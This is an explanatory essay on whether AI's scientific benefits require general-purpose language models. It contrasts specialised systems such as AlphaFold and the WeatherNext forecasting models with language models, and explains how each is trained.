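# Do the scientific and technical benefits of AI require general-purpose language models?

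## What the question asks

Scientists use two broad kinds of artificial intelligence. One kind does a single scientific job, such as predicting the shape of a protein or the path of a storm. The other is the general-purpose language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train it on an enormous range of text, and it will attempt almost any task a person can put into words. Companies that build general-purpose models often point to what the models could do for medicine and basic research. Researchers disagree about whether those benefits depend on general-purpose models, partly because they mean different things by the question.

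Two recent cases show the contrast. In October 2025 WeatherNext, a weather model from Google DeepMind, gave an 80 per cent chance of Hurricane Melissa striking Jamaica at Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, five days before it did, according to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center made the official forecast, and its forecasters consulted WeatherNext alongside older physics-based models. WeatherNext takes in the state of the atmosphere and returns later states, with tracks and wind speeds for any cyclones, but it cannot write text.

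Seven months later OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its language models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The conjecture concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and was not trained specifically for mathematics. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since the model was internal to the company. Even if it is true, the model could still have seen mathematics in its training, and Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, credits such systems with encyclopaedic knowledge of the subject.

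People can cite the hurricane as evidence that specialised models are enough, or the conjecture as evidence that science needs general ones. We can't conclude much from either case until we define what "general" covers and what it would mean to "require" a general model.

### Four properties in one word

The terms "advanced AI" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) usually combine several properties. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better. This definition is reasonable, but it combines how many tasks a system can do, how much it does without supervision, and how well it does them. Debates about language models add a fourth property, whether the system learned by imitating people.

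Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it in six steps, from a system that can do nothing useful, through one that plays a single game, to one that can do everything people do with their minds. Developers train a specialised model, often called narrow AI, for one scientific task or one kind of scientific data, so it sits near the bottom of this scale. A general language model sits much higher. It is trained on a very broad range of text, and often on images and computer code.

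European law has had to turn this difference into a test. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from two signs of generality: training that takes more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, and the ability to produce language, or images or video from a written prompt. The Commission includes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it holds that no other kind of output gives such breadth. Under the guidelines, neither the amount of training nor the ability to produce text is enough to make a model general-purpose. A chess or weather model is excluded even if its training took ten times the threshold, and so is a model that can only transcribe speech, even though its output is text.

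Developers first train a language model to imitate people by having it predict text that people wrote, though later stages of training make it less purely an imitator. WeatherNext instead learned to predict what the air actually did, using nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Imitation and generality tend to go together because human writing covers so many subjects, but a narrow system can also imitate people. The speech transcriber copies human transcripts and can do nothing else, and AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, learned partly from the games of professional players. A system that copies people closely might also inherit their methods, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that many superhuman results so far, in board games and in protein structure,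 seem to come from methods quite unlike ours.

Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt a scale from the car industry, running from 0 (the system acts only as a person dictates) to 5 (no oversight at all). A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality, since all it does is drive. ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo can act only on a Go board, but it gets the same autonomy score as a later language model with access to software tools, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a separate score for how much of the world a system can affect.

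Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently, whereas Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. In discussions of AI for science, the useful sense is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and can use software, databases or laboratory equipment. The same model can be used in a chatbot or an agent, depending on the software around it and what people allow it to do.

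The remaining property is level of ability. A scale by Morris and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise, compares systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system matches the median, an "expert" system the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the scale that classes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman narrow systems.

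Weather forecasting is a less clear case. Google DeepMind cites the National Hurricane Center's figures to show that WeatherNext was the best individual model of the 2025 season for storm track and strength. But the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* says that the official forecast, made by people who read all the models, is more skilful over many storms than any single model.

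In this debate, "human-level ability" means matching skilled people across most intellectual tasks, so it requires both ability and generality. AlphaFold outperforms the best scientists at its one task but is far from human-level in this sense. The phrase corresponds roughly to a "competent" general system on the scale by Morris and colleagues. They thought no system had reached that level in 2024, but that rating is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

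Here is how five kinds of system compare on the four properties.

| System | Generality | Imitation of people | Autonomy | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model (AlphaFold) | One task | None: learns from measured structures and protein sequences | None: returns a prediction on request | Better than the best scientists at that task |
| Weather model (WeatherNext) | A family of related forecasts | None: learns from past weather | None: forecasters decide what to do | Best single hurricane model of 2025, though expert forecasters with many models claim an edge |
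| Chess engine (Stockfish) | One game | Little: searches through possible moves | Picks its own moves, within a game | Better than any human player |
| Chatbot | Wide | Strong in the first stage of training | Low: answers, and a person acts on the answer | Uneven across tasks |
| Research agent | Wide, from the language model inside it | As for the chatbot | Higher: plans and carries out many steps | Uneven, and hard to measure |

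The systems in the table with the clearest claim to superhuman ability are also among the narrowest. The chatbot and the research agent may contain the same model and differ only in autonomy, so an objection to research agents need not be an objection to general models. The system that disproved the Erdős conjecture looks closer to the chatbot. People chose the problem, the model produced the proof's mathematics in one go (as Alon and colleagues report), and people checked it. OpenAI calls this an autonomous solution, which is fair in that nobody helped with the argument, but running a laboratory takes much more autonomy.

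### Four readings of "require"

The claim that the benefits of AI require general models could mean any of the following:

1. Without general models, AI would bring no scientific or technical benefits.
2. Some of the benefits come only with general models, while others do not need them.
3. Specialised models could bring the same benefits, but general models bring them sooner or more cheaply.
4. Specialised models bring the benefits, but people need general models to build or operate them.

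At least two systems refute the claim that AI would have no scientific or technical benefits without general-purpose language models. AlphaFold's developers had published it by 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A predicted protein structure is not yet a medicine, but a better hurricane forecast is useful by anyone's standard. The National Hurricane Center's *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) calls Google DeepMind's model "very useful" in its first season of live work. Few people, if pressed, would say that AI has no benefits without general-purpose language models, but anyone who offers protein structures as a reason to build ever more general models comes close to implying it.

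It is much harder to show that some benefits come only with general models. One example would be enough, but it has to show that nothing else would have worked. The Erdős result shows that a general model was sufficient for one hard problem, but not that it was necessary. The proof applies algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane, which suggests that breadth helped, but both fields are mathematics, and a model that knew only mathematics might have made the same connection. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine mathematicians, lists what a human discoverer would have needed: time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in generalising the old construction, and a good knowledge of class field theory. The combination is rare, but each of these can be found among mathematicians.

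This reading is also true almost by definition if the benefits include the convenience of one assistant that will help with anything, since only a general model can provide that. The disagreement worth having is about results that can be named without mentioning the tool, such as a drug or a theorem.

"Sooner or cheaper" is a matter of degree, and no single example can settle it. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same task and count their full costs. The specialised model's costs include the labour of gathering data and training again for each new problem, and the general model's include a share of a very large training bill. "Sooner" also has to be quantified, because saving two weeks in designing a molecule may hardly matter if the trials take years, while cutting a decade from the whole path to a treatment would matter a great deal.

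The way some laboratories have begun to work lends some support to the idea that general models are needed to build or operate specialised ones. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "expert tools", which a scientist sets up, runs and interprets, from agents that combine several tools and carry out whole stages of a study. One of its examples, Coscientist, planned and executed a chemical reaction. Such an agent could use a protein-structure model much as a biologist does, and a language model can also write code for a new specialised model. But AlphaFold's developers built it before such help was widely available, so the strict version of the claim is false, at least for the past. The claim could still hold as a forecast that there will be more specialised models worth having than people to build and run them. This is plausible, but it concerns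 speed and cost, much like the claim that general models bring the same benefits sooner or more cheaply.

Each of these claims also has a weaker and a stronger form, depending on how capable the general model must be. A chemist may well need a language model that writes competent code but have no use for one that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. The argument for continuing to develop models until they reach human-level ability depends on the stronger form, which examples of what existing models can do don't prove on their own.

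### What hangs on the answer

Views on the question fall into three groups. The first holds that specialised, controllable tools are enough. Aguirre, for example, wants to prevent the development of AGI and build such tools instead. The second holds that science needs general systems. OpenAI, for example, argues that a model able to keep a long mathematical argument coherent will also be useful in biology, physics and medicine. The third group takes a position in between. Some in this group would keep some generality and give up something else, usually autonomy, while others would have a general model direct the work and specialised models make the predictions.

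The answer determines what the world would lose if governments or companies slowed down general-purpose models. Lawmakers can regulate these models separately from specialized ones, as the European Union already does. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risks, and it requires their providers to also test them and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's interpretation, these rules do not cover a model that only forecasts the weather.

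A government could therefore restrict general models and leave specialised ones alone. If general models only speed up progress, restricting them would delay the benefits, and one can try to estimate that delay and weigh it against the risks avoided. The loss would be greater if some treatments or discoveries would never come without general models. If the builders of specialised models have come to depend on general ones, a restriction would also slow work on the specialised models it was meant to exempt. The effects also depend on which property the rule targets. A limit on autonomy could stop a research agent but leave the chatbot in place, while a ceiling on ability could leave both in use at their present level.

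## How protein-structure, weather and climate models work

AlphaFold and WeatherNext, like the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters). During training, software compares the network's output with a correct answer and adjusts the parameters to bring the next output a little closer. The correct answer is a structure determined in a laboratory for a protein model, and the weather that followed for a weather model.

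### From a protein's sequence to its shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids quickly, but determining the protein's shape can take years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the structures of about 100,000 different proteins were known, compared with billions of sequences. Their system, AlphaFold 2, predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens from a protein's sequence.

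Before AlphaFold's neural network runs, search software looks through sequence databases for related proteins, many from other species, and writes their sequences in rows so that corresponding positions share a column. Biologists call the result a multiple sequence alignment. One of the databases, which AlphaFold's developers built, covers about 2.2 billion sequences. If laboratories have already solved the structures of a few related proteins, AlphaFold can use those too.

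The alignment matters because it contains evolutionary evidence of a protein's shape. Suppose that position 20 has a positive charge, position 85 has a negative one, and the two touch in the folded protein. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 would weaken the fold, but a second mutation at position 85 could repair it. The two columns of the alignment will therefore tend to change together across many species, even though 64 amino acids lie between the positions. The first AlphaFold, from 2018, used such correlated mutations, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains. These correlations suggest contact but don't prove it, since positions 20 and 85 might also change together because both touch a third position.

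AlphaFold 2 keeps two tables of numbers. One describes the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The other, the pair representation, has a cell for every pair of positions, so a protein of 300 amino acids needs 90,000 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers that comes to encode how the two positions relate in space. The network updates both tables in a series of 48 blocks called the Evoformer.

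Within each block, the alignment changes the pair representation. In outline, the update to the cell for positions i and j is

Δz<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> m<sub>si</sub> ⊗ m<sub>sj</sub>

where m<sub>si</sub> is the list of numbers for position i in sequence s, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The sum runs over all the sequences, so two positions that vary together can produce a different total from two that vary independently. The pair representation also affects which parts of the alignment the network gives most weight to, so each table helps to refine the other.

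The cells of the pair representation must be consistent with one another to describe a real object. If position 20 is close to position 50, and 50 is close to 85, then 20 can't be far from 85, because no side of a triangle is longer than the other two sides together. AlphaFold therefore updates the pair i–j using the pairs i–k and k–j, for each possible third position k. One version of this update multiplies the values in the cells for those two sides. The other uses attention, a method also used in language models, to weight some inputs more heavily than others. Jumper and colleagues found that either version gave accurate structures on its own, and that combining them worked better.

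The next part of the network, the structure module, converts all this into positions in space. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with its own location and orientation. All of them start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them over several rounds. It can break the chain while doing this, so it can adjust every part of the protein at once without rejoining the chain after each move. If the whole protein is rotated, the calculation rotates with it, so the network does not have to learn from examples that a rotated protein is still the same protein. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains. Finally, conventional physics software repairs impossible bonds, although this does not make the structure measurably more accurate.

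AlphaFold then feeds its output back in and runs the whole network again, which its developers call recycling. Jumper and colleagues examined 192 intermediate structures, one from each of the network's 48 blocks on each of four passes. The network reached the final shape of LmrP, a bacterial protein, within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the structure repeatedly and needed nearly its full depth.

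### AlphaFold's training and accuracy

Training requires a single number for how wrong a predicted structure is. AlphaFold's main one is the frame-aligned point error. To compute it, software takes one amino acid, lays its predicted location and orientation over the true ones, and measures how far every atom in the protein then lies from its true place. It repeats this for every amino acid and averages the distances. Leaving out scaling constants, the formula is

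loss = (1 / N<sub>frames</sub>N<sub>atoms</sub>) Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> min(d<sub>ki</sub>, c)

d<sub>ki</sub> = ‖R<sub>k</sub><sup>−1</sup>(x<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>k</sub>) − R′<sub>k</sub><sup>−1</sup>(x′<sub>i</sub> − t′<sub>k</sub>)‖

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the predicted position of atom i, t<sub>k</sub> and R<sub>k</sub> are the predicted location and orientation of amino acid k, and the primes mark the true values. The expression R<sub>k</sub><sup>−1</sup>(x<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>k</sub>) is the position of atom i measured from amino acid k. The cap c limits how much any one badly placed atom can add to the error.

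Measuring from each amino acid in turn makes the loss depend most on local detail, such as how a side chain sits against its neighbours. It also penalises mirror images. A loss that compared only the distances between atoms would give a protein and its reflection the same score, because those distances are the same in both.

Jumper and colleagues added several smaller losses. One measures how well the network predicts some amino acids that are hidden in the alignment, a task they borrowed from BERT, an early language model.

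The true structures came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, in entries released up to 30 April 2018. Google DeepMind trained the network on about 10 million samples, each a random stretch of 256 amino acids, in batches of 128. This took roughly a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, plus four days of fine-tuning on longer stretches. The team also used an early version to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and drew 75 per cent of the final model's training examples from them. Jumper and colleagues report that training on the measured structures alone was enough for high accuracy, and that adding the predictions improved it considerably.

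For each amino acid, AlphaFold also predicts its own accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The score, pLDDT, estimates how well the distances between nearby atoms will match the measured structure. Across 10,795 protein chains whose structures became public after the training data ended, a fitted line showed that an average pLDDT of 90 corresponded to an actual score of about 89. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT is a useful guide, but the prediction for an individual protein can be more or less accurate than its score suggests.

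The best-known test of AlphaFold was CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind contest that has run since 1994. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes how entrants predict protein structures from their sequences while other groups determine the structures experimentally. AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångström (ten-billionths of a metre), while the next best entrant's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. Both error figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each structure, which reduces the effect of experimental flaws but can also hide real mistakes. On 3,144 later protein chains without a close relative in the training data, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångström, which is higher than in the contest but still about the width of a carbon atom.

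AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on its alignment of related sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 of them, while finding more than 100 adds little. It is also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins. This is partly because training rewards the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, regardless of what else was present when the laboratory measured it.

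Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to several molecules at once in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. AlphaFold 3 can predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include many drugs. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, the new version replaces the Evoformer with a simpler part, the Pairformer, that works on the pairs alone.

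AlphaFold 3 also has a new last stage, which uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts with a random cloud of atoms and shifts them step by step towards a plausible structure, as *Review of AlphaFold 3* outlines. The earlier approach of moving amino acids around suits proteins, but drug molecules usually contain no amino acids. AlphaFold 3 can therefore handle more kinds of molecule than its predecessor, but it is not general in the way a language model is, because its input is still molecules and its output is still their structure.

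### GraphCast and the ten-day forecast

Weather services have traditionally made forecasts by solving the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a supercomputer. GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) instead learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and it contains none of those equations.

Training GraphCast required a complete record of past weather, which no set of instruments provides. Balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites measure different things in different places at different times. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts fills the gaps by running a physics-based model over past decades and correcting it with the observations. The result, called a reanalysis, is a consistent estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. GraphCast's developers trained it on the Centre's ERA5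 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017. GraphCast does not use physics equations to make forecasts, but it still depends a good deal on physics because a physics-based model helped produce its training data.

One state of the atmosphere is a very large object. ERA5 divides the globe into a grid with points every quarter of a degree, which gives 721 latitudes and 1,440 longitudes. At each point GraphCast handles 5 variables at the surface, such as temperature and pressure, and 6 more at each of 37 heights, which makes 227. A single state thus has

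721 × 1,440 × 227 = 235,680,480

values, or about 236 million. GraphCast takes in two such states, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses this prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps make ten days, and the full forecast contains about 9.4 billion numbers.

A latitude-longitude grid is awkward to calculate on because its points crowd together near the poles, so GraphCast moves the data to a more even mesh. To build this mesh, GraphCast's developers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, and split every triangle into four. They did this six times, pushing the new corners out to the surface of a sphere, which gave 40,962 points. They also kept the long connections from the coarser versions alongside the short ones.

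The network has three parts. An encoder gathers information from the grid onto the mesh. A processor then passes information between connected mesh points in 16 rounds, and the long connections let a weather system affect distant points within a few rounds. A decoder converts the result back to the grid as a change, which the model adds to the current state. The network has 36.7 million parameters, fewer than the number of values in its input.

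GraphCast's loss is a weighted squared error. Averaged over starting times, forecast steps and grid points i, it is

Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> a<sub>i</sub> (x̂<sub>ij</sub> − x<sub>ij</sub>)²

where x̂<sub>ij</sub> is the predicted value of variable j at point i and x<sub>ij</sub> is the value in ERA5. The factor s<sub>j</sub> puts the variables on a common scale by dividing by how much each one normally varies from one step to the next. The area a<sub>i</sub> stops the crowded points near the poles from counting too much. The weight w<sub>j</sub> is a choice by the developers, who gave more importance to the dense air near the ground than to the thin air high up.

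Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, the European Centre's most accurate single forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time for 2018. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3 per cent of them. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, where GraphCast's training gave errors the least weight. When the two highest levels were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7 per cent of the remaining combinations.

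In most of the training, about 300,000 rounds, the network predicted a single step. In a further 11,000 rounds it predicted up to 12 steps in a row, so that it learned to handle its own errors. Training took four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. The trained network produces a forecast in less than a minute on one chip. The European Centre's system needed about an hour on a cluster with 11,664 cores, though it worked on a finer grid.

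### From one forecast to many

Minimising squared error can make forecasts blurry. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which shows weak winds over both tracks and matches neither. GraphCast's forecasts become blurry at longer ranges. To test whether this explained its lead, Lam and colleagues also blurred the HRES forecasts in the way that most improved their scores. GraphCast still did better on 88 per cent of targets, so blurring did not explain most of its lead. But a blurred map is of little use to someone who needs to know how bad a storm could get.

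Weather services deal with this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions and show the range of possible outcomes. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) produces ensembles by diffusion, the method AlphaFold 3 later used for molecules. For each 12-hour step, GenCast starts with random noise and repeatedly refines it into a weather state that could plausibly follow the previous two. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Different noise gives a different forecast, and each forecast shows sharply defined storms in specific places.

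Scoring an ensemble takes a measure that accounts for its spread. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, y is the actual outcome, and E stands for the average. A lower score is better. The first term raises the score when forecasts are far from the outcome, and the second lowers it when forecasts differ from each other. An ensemble gets the best average score when its spread matches the real uncertainty, so adding extreme forecasts just to widen the spread doesn't help.

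Price and colleagues compared GenCast's forecasts for 2019 with those of ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, on 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GenCast scored significantly better on 97.4 per cent of them. (Google's list of its weather papers now gives 96 per cent.) The researchers scored each system against the analysis it started from, which is a fair comparison, but each analysis is itself a model's estimate of the weather. They left rainfall out of the main results because they did not trust ERA5's figures for it.

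Diffusion is slow because every step needs many refinements. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet et al., 2025) presents the design behind WeatherNext 2, which avoids this. It puts a small set of random numbers into the network's internal calculations, so a single pass gives one complete possible state and a new set of numbers gives another. The developers train it directly on the CRPS. Google says WeatherNext 2 makes its 64 forecasts eight times faster than the version of GenCast that Google offers to users. Google developed a cyclone version of the design with the US National Hurricane Center, the UK Met Office and CIRA, an American research institute. Forecasters consulted a model from that line during Hurricane Melissa.

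The current version, WeatherNext 3, came out on 3 September 2026. It supplies forecasts to Google's search engine, maps and Gemini chatbot (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). Earlier versions started only from the European Centre's analysis, which comes out every six hours and is always 6 to 12 hours old. The new model also takes in satellite images that are about an hour old and produces a new 15-day forecast every hour (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). For rain, this gives two to three hours of extra warning.

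WeatherNext 3 also learned from direct measurements, including those from about 20,000 weather stations on land. It can predict temperature and humidity for any point on Earth, given the altitude and whether the point is on land or sea. At first it made large errors in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The developers reduced these errors by adding artificial stations with values taken from the physics-based analysis.

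At stations not used in its training, the model's short-range temperature forecasts had up to 40 per cent less error than ENS in 2024. This probably overstates the gain for people who use forecasts, because weather services usually correct raw output for local conditions before issuing it, whereas Rasp and colleagues adjusted ENS only for altitude. For rain, the reduction in error depended on the data used for comparison: up to 60 per cent against a satellite record that was also among the model's training targets, up to 30 per cent against American radar, and up to 10 per cent against rain gauges.

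The European Centre now runs a learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based one. It upgraded AIFS ENS to a second version on 12 May 2026. In a short test that Google ran over six weeks in July and August, Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3 beat AIFS ENS by about 10 per cent on average in the first week of the forecast, for conditions above the surface. The Greek news site Insider.gr reports that WeatherNext 3 was also the most accurate model on a benchmark by Brightband, a weather start-up, ahead of systems from Microsoft, Nvidia and the European Centre.

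None of these systems has entirely replaced the physics-based models. AIFS ENS starts from the same initial conditions as ENS, and WeatherNext 3 still requires the European Centre's analysis as well as satellite images. If the Centre stopped running its physical model, both would lose their usual starting point.

### Why climate is harder

A weather model predicts the next few days of weather from the current state of the atmosphere. A climate model has to predict the statistics of weather decades ahead, such as how often a region will have a severe drought, in a world with more carbon dioxide than today.

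The training record is much thinner for climate projection than for weather forecasting. The 39 years of data that GraphCast's developers used contain about 57,000 six-hourly states, which give about as many examples of how the weather changes over six hours. But they cover only about four decades of climate, none as warm as the decades planners want to know about. A network trained only on the past therefore has no examples of how a much warmer atmosphere behaves. Its projections also cannot be checked soon, whereas a ten-day forecast can be checked within two weeks.

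Errors also have far longer to accumulate. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, while a century takes more than 146,000. If a model creates a tiny amount of water or heat from nothing at each step, the error will hardly matter after ten days, but it could ruin a simulation of the year 2100.

One response is to keep the physics where it is reliable. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, a hybrid model. It solves the equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere in the conventional way, and uses a neural network for processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation, which conventional models approximate roughly. The equations of motion will still hold in a warmer world. The neural network is less certain to remain accurate, but it works from local conditions, and hot, humid air that is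 new to northern Europe may already be in its training data from the tropics.

The hybrid design has drawbacks. Price and colleagues noted in 2023 that NeuralGCM's ensembles could compete with those of weather services, but at a resolution of 1.4 degrees, or about 155 kilometres at the equator. They expected serious difficulties in scaling it up. The coarse grid matters less for climate work than for forecasting tomorrow's storm, and Google presents NeuralGCM as a fast way to run large ensembles over long periods.

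Researchers can also combine physics and learning by training a network, called a climate emulator, on the output of a conventional climate model. The conventional model can simulate worlds with doubled or quadrupled carbon dioxide, so the training data can include warm conditions missing from the historical record. The emulator then reproduces the model's behaviour with much less computation, so people can test many more scenarios. It also reproduces the model's mistakes, such as any error in how clouds respond to warming.

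### What the models have in common

A computer can score the output of all these systems against measurements, for example by calculating how far a predicted atom is from its measured position or how many degrees off a temperature forecast is. The developers can therefore run millions of rounds of training without a person judging each output. The measurements aren't perfect, as the disagreement between the rain records shows, but they give the network a target that doesn't depend on human judgement.

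Developers also fix the form of a model's output in advance. GraphCast produces only maps of 227 variables. To track cyclones with it, Lam and colleagues had to write separate software that searched the maps for storms. WeatherNext 3 produces the tracks directly, but only because its developers trained it on records of past cyclones. A user who wants a new kind of output from such a model usually needs a programmer and may also need more training data.

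The scientific knowledge built into AlphaFold and GraphCast is mostly geometry. AlphaFold contains the rules of triangles and rotations, but it learned to place hydrogen bonds correctly without a rule for them. Jumper and colleagues credit the built-in geometry with letting the network learn far more efficiently from a limited number of proteins. GraphCast contains the shape of a sphere but no equations of motion. NeuralGCM also includes physical laws, because the data cannot cover the conditions of interest.

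These models differ from language models more in their training data than in their mathematics, since none of them trained on text about people. AlphaFold uses attention, as language models do, and part of its training was to fill in hidden amino acids in a sequence, much as the language model BERT learned by filling in hidden words in sentences that people had written.

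## How general language models are trained, and in what sense they imitate people

Developers first train a general language model to predict text that people wrote. They then train it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. For the models that now do mathematics and research, they also use problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Predicting the next word

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the network takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is

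L = −(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> ln p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

where x<sub>t</sub> is the token that actually came next and T is the number of tokens predicted. The loss would be zero only if the network had given every actual token a probability of 1.

A network might be trained on the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees", with each word as one token and the first word given. Many words can follow "Water", so the network might give "boils" a probability of only 0.02, then give 0.5 to "at", 0.4 to "100" and 0.8 to "degrees". The negative logarithms are 3.91, 0.69, 0.92 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.44. Training adjusts the parameters to make these four words slightly more probable in these positions. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next word in the document. Developers can therefore use almost any text, and Meta trained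 its Llama 3.1 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the online database *Compute-intensive models*.

This kind of prediction amounts to imitation because of what minimises the loss. Suppose that nine writers in ten complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and one in ten wrongly puts "Sydney". A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 on that word. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.47, although it is closer to the truth. In general, the expected loss is

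E[L] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the distribution of what people write in that context and p is the model's prediction. H(q) measures how unpredictable the writers are, and no model can reduce it. KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers', and it is zero only when the two match. The best possible model therefore reproduces the writers' habits, including their mistakes. It can also learn that mistakes are rarer in an encyclopaedia than on a quiz forum, and imitate the writers of each accordingly.

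Predicting text can be harder than writing it, though. Someone writing an arithmetic exercise can choose 47 and 53, multiply them, and then write "The prime factors of 2,491 are 47 and 53". A model predicting that sentence from left to right has to work out the factors from 2,491. Human writing also records facts about nature. A table of melting points contains chemists' measurements, so a model that predicts the numbers well has learned something about the substances as well as the chemists. "Imitation" is a fair name for the training objective, but it doesn't imply that the model learns only about people, or that it is limited to what any one writer of its training text could do.

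Training on varied text gives a model varied abilities because learning many different tasks reduces the same loss. A network that can translate is much better at predicting the French translation that follows an English paragraph, and one that can program is better at predicting the code that follows a comment. The training text for Megatron-Turing, a 2021 model from Microsoft and Nvidia, included books, news, medical abstracts and a question-and-answer site. Developers can also change the proportions of each kind of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on 60 per cent code, 10 per cent mathematics and 30 per cent ordinary language.

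A model trained this way can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. For example, a user might give three chemical names with their formulas, then a fourth name alone. The most likely continuation is the fourth formula. GraphCast cannot do anything similar because its output is fixed.

### From continuing text to answering questions

A model trained only to predict the next token, called a base model, continues documents. Given "List three causes of drought", it might produce another exam question, because such lines often appear in exam papers. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses. The loss is usually the same as before, so the model is still learning to imitate, but it now imitates chosen answers instead of whatever people happened to write.

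Instruction tuning can take very little computation. Google instruction-tuned its PaLM model in 37 hours on 512 chips, using about 0.2 per cent of the computation that had gone into the base model. Google had tuned an earlier model, FLAN, on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, and this also improved its performance on types of task left out of the tuning. Such small amounts of extra training probably work because the base model already has most of the relevant ability.

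Writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one, which is the reason for the next stage. People compare two of the model's answers and choose the better. Developers use the choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

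A lead of 2 points, for example, means people should choose answer A about 88 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

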